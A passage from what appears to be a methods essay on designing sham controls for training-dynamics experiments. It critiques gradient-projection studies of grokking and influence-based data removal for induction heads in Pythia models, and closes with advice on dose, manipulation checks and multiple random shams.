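The manipulation check is ambiguous as well. Truong and colleagues write that mixing kept the spectral entropy above its critical value of about 0.61, but all ten mixed runs without norm matching eventually generalised. Either the entropy fell later in those runs or they generalised without it falling. A fall in entropy is also not sufficient for generalisation. In a feed-forward network learning addition modulo 41, the entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. That failure may be specific to the setup, since the feed-forward network in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*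 did generalise on addition modulo 59.

### Restricting training to a few directions

A sham can also be too weak. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, first trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and recorded how its attention weights moved. From each of the eight attention matrices, Xu took the two directions that accounted for most of the movement, giving 16 directions in all. In a second run, from step 500 onwards, Xu replaced the gradient *g* with

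*g*(inside) + (1 − *s*) *g*(outside),

where *g*(inside) is the part of the gradient along the 16 learned directions, *g*(outside) is the rest, and *s* is the strength of the intervention.

The formula keeps the learned directions and weakens everything else. At *s* = 1, the network could move only along those 16 directions, and none of the 12 runs (four arithmetic operations with three seeds each) generalised. At *s* = 0.75, generalisation came 600 to 800 steps (20–25%) late. Random sets of 16 directions shifted the timing of generalisation by fewer than 50 steps at intermediate strengths.

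Xu concludes in one place that grokking needs movement outside the learned directions, and in another that it needs movement along them. The experiment can't support the second conclusion, because it never blocked movement along those directions. To test the second conclusion, Xu would have to weaken *g*(inside) and leave *g*(outside) alone.

Xu reports that at full strength (*s* = 1), both the learned directions and random ones stopped generalisation, because any 16 directions are too few for a network with about 290,000 weights. The case that the learned directions have a special role therefore depends on the intermediate strengths, where only they delayed generalisation.

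But the random sham was probably too mild there. A random set of 16 directions contains on average 16/290,000 of the gradient's squared length, or about 0.006%. At *s* = 0.75, the random version therefore multiplies almost the whole gradient by 0.25. AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so we expect almost no effect. The learned directions probably contain much more of the gradient, so weakening the rest also changes the direction of the update.

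A stronger sham would use directions that contain about as much of the gradient but come from elsewhere, such as a run on another task. Researchers could then check that the two interventions disturb training equally by comparing the changes the optimiser makes to the weights under each.

The follow-up study, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied similar interventions to SCAN, in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and to a task that involves tracking the depth of nested brackets. Removing the gradient outside the learned directions delayed generalisation on both tasks, whereas it had prevented it in the earlier study. Generalisation took about 28,500 steps on SCAN, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs, and about 4,500 steps on brackets, compared with 2,900. The listed conditions don't include a random projection, so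 any equally severe restriction might cause these delays.

In the same experiments, a single push to the weights made the bracket model generalise about 50% sooner. The push followed the difference between the weights produced by training on two batches in one order and those produced by the reverse order. Repeated random noise at right angles to the gradient gave a speed-up of about 40%. The paper treats this noise as a milder version of the push, but it also resembles a sham control because its direction is random. Much of the benefit may come from disturbing the weights in general, although the single push and the repeated noise were not matched in dose.

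### Choosing training examples by their influence

Researchers can use random examples as a sham control when they change the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the examples that help induction heads form in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used an influence function, which estimates from gradients how a measure of the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Their measure was the model's ability to copy in random sequences, and they considered only the weights of a chosen head.

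They then trained the models again through the period in which the heads normally form. In some runs they ignored the gradients from the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, and in others they repeated those examples. Removing the influential examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples made little difference. They found the same pattern for previous-token heads.

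The random sham controls well for the amount of data. Induction heads kept developing even when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95% of the examples during part of this period, so losing 10% of the training signal is very unlikely to explain the targeted result.

Random examples are a weaker control for the kind of data, because they differ from the most influential examples in many ways besides their influence on induction heads. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings that repeat a few characters. The influential examples for different induction heads overlapped much more with each other than with those for other heads, which counts against the idea that the method simply picks examples that affect every head. A more direct test would train the models again with the most influential examples for some other head as the sham.

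In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these runs, which the paper presents as causal evidence that the heads produce it. The random sham can't establish that link, because repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately, so the common-cause objection to data changes applies here too. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out such hidden causes.

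In most of the comparisons, the targeted runs also ended with head scores similar to those of ordinary runs. The chosen examples mainly changed when the heads formed, not whether they did. The schedule had side effects too, as spreading natural examples through training worked better than inserting them close together. The team attributes this difference to a shock to the optimiser. A fair sham control therefore has to insert its examples on the same schedule as the targeted run.

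### Designing controls that can do their job

Researchers should run manipulation checks on the sham as well as the real intervention. The sham should leave the target mechanism alone but change the weight norm, logit scale, training loss and size of the weight updates about as much as the real intervention does. If the sham barely changes these, its lack of effect is only weak evidence that the real intervention's content matters. If it changes them much more, as when Howe's random groups delayed memorisation, the comparison can exaggerate the importance of that content.

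Several shams are better than one, especially if each rules out a different explanation. Random versions of the same sham can also differ in their effects, as the random directions did in the fine-tuning experiments on sycophancy. As in the earlier rank calculation, a real intervention would have a larger effect than all three random versions 25% of the time by chance, and lowering that to 5% takes 19 versions. Running more seeds of a single random version doesn't solve this problem, because that version may be unusual.

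The real intervention and the sham should each be tested at several doses. Almost any intervention will prevent learning if it is strong enough, so a dose at which both prevent it in every run provides no evidence about the target. The most informative doses are those where the sham has a measurable effect and the real intervention has a clearly different one. The tests should also include low doses, where side effects are often smaller.

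Varying a side effect separately, over a range of sizes, can show whether it is large enough to matter. For example, raising the norm while keeping the learning rate fixed makes each update smaller relative to the weights. In the experiments behind the weight-norm delay law, raising the norm by 15% changed the timing of grokking at least as much as an eightfold change in the learning rate did. The accompanying change in relative step size is therefore far too small to explain the delay.

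For a replay, researchers should first check that a plain run can learn the task at the recorded values within the available budget. If it can't, they can try smaller changes in the side variable, extend training, or run the replay in the other direction. They should also record the variables they did not match. In Howe's experiment, the weight norm matched perfectly between the two runs, but the logits showed that the plain run had stopped learning for a separate reason.
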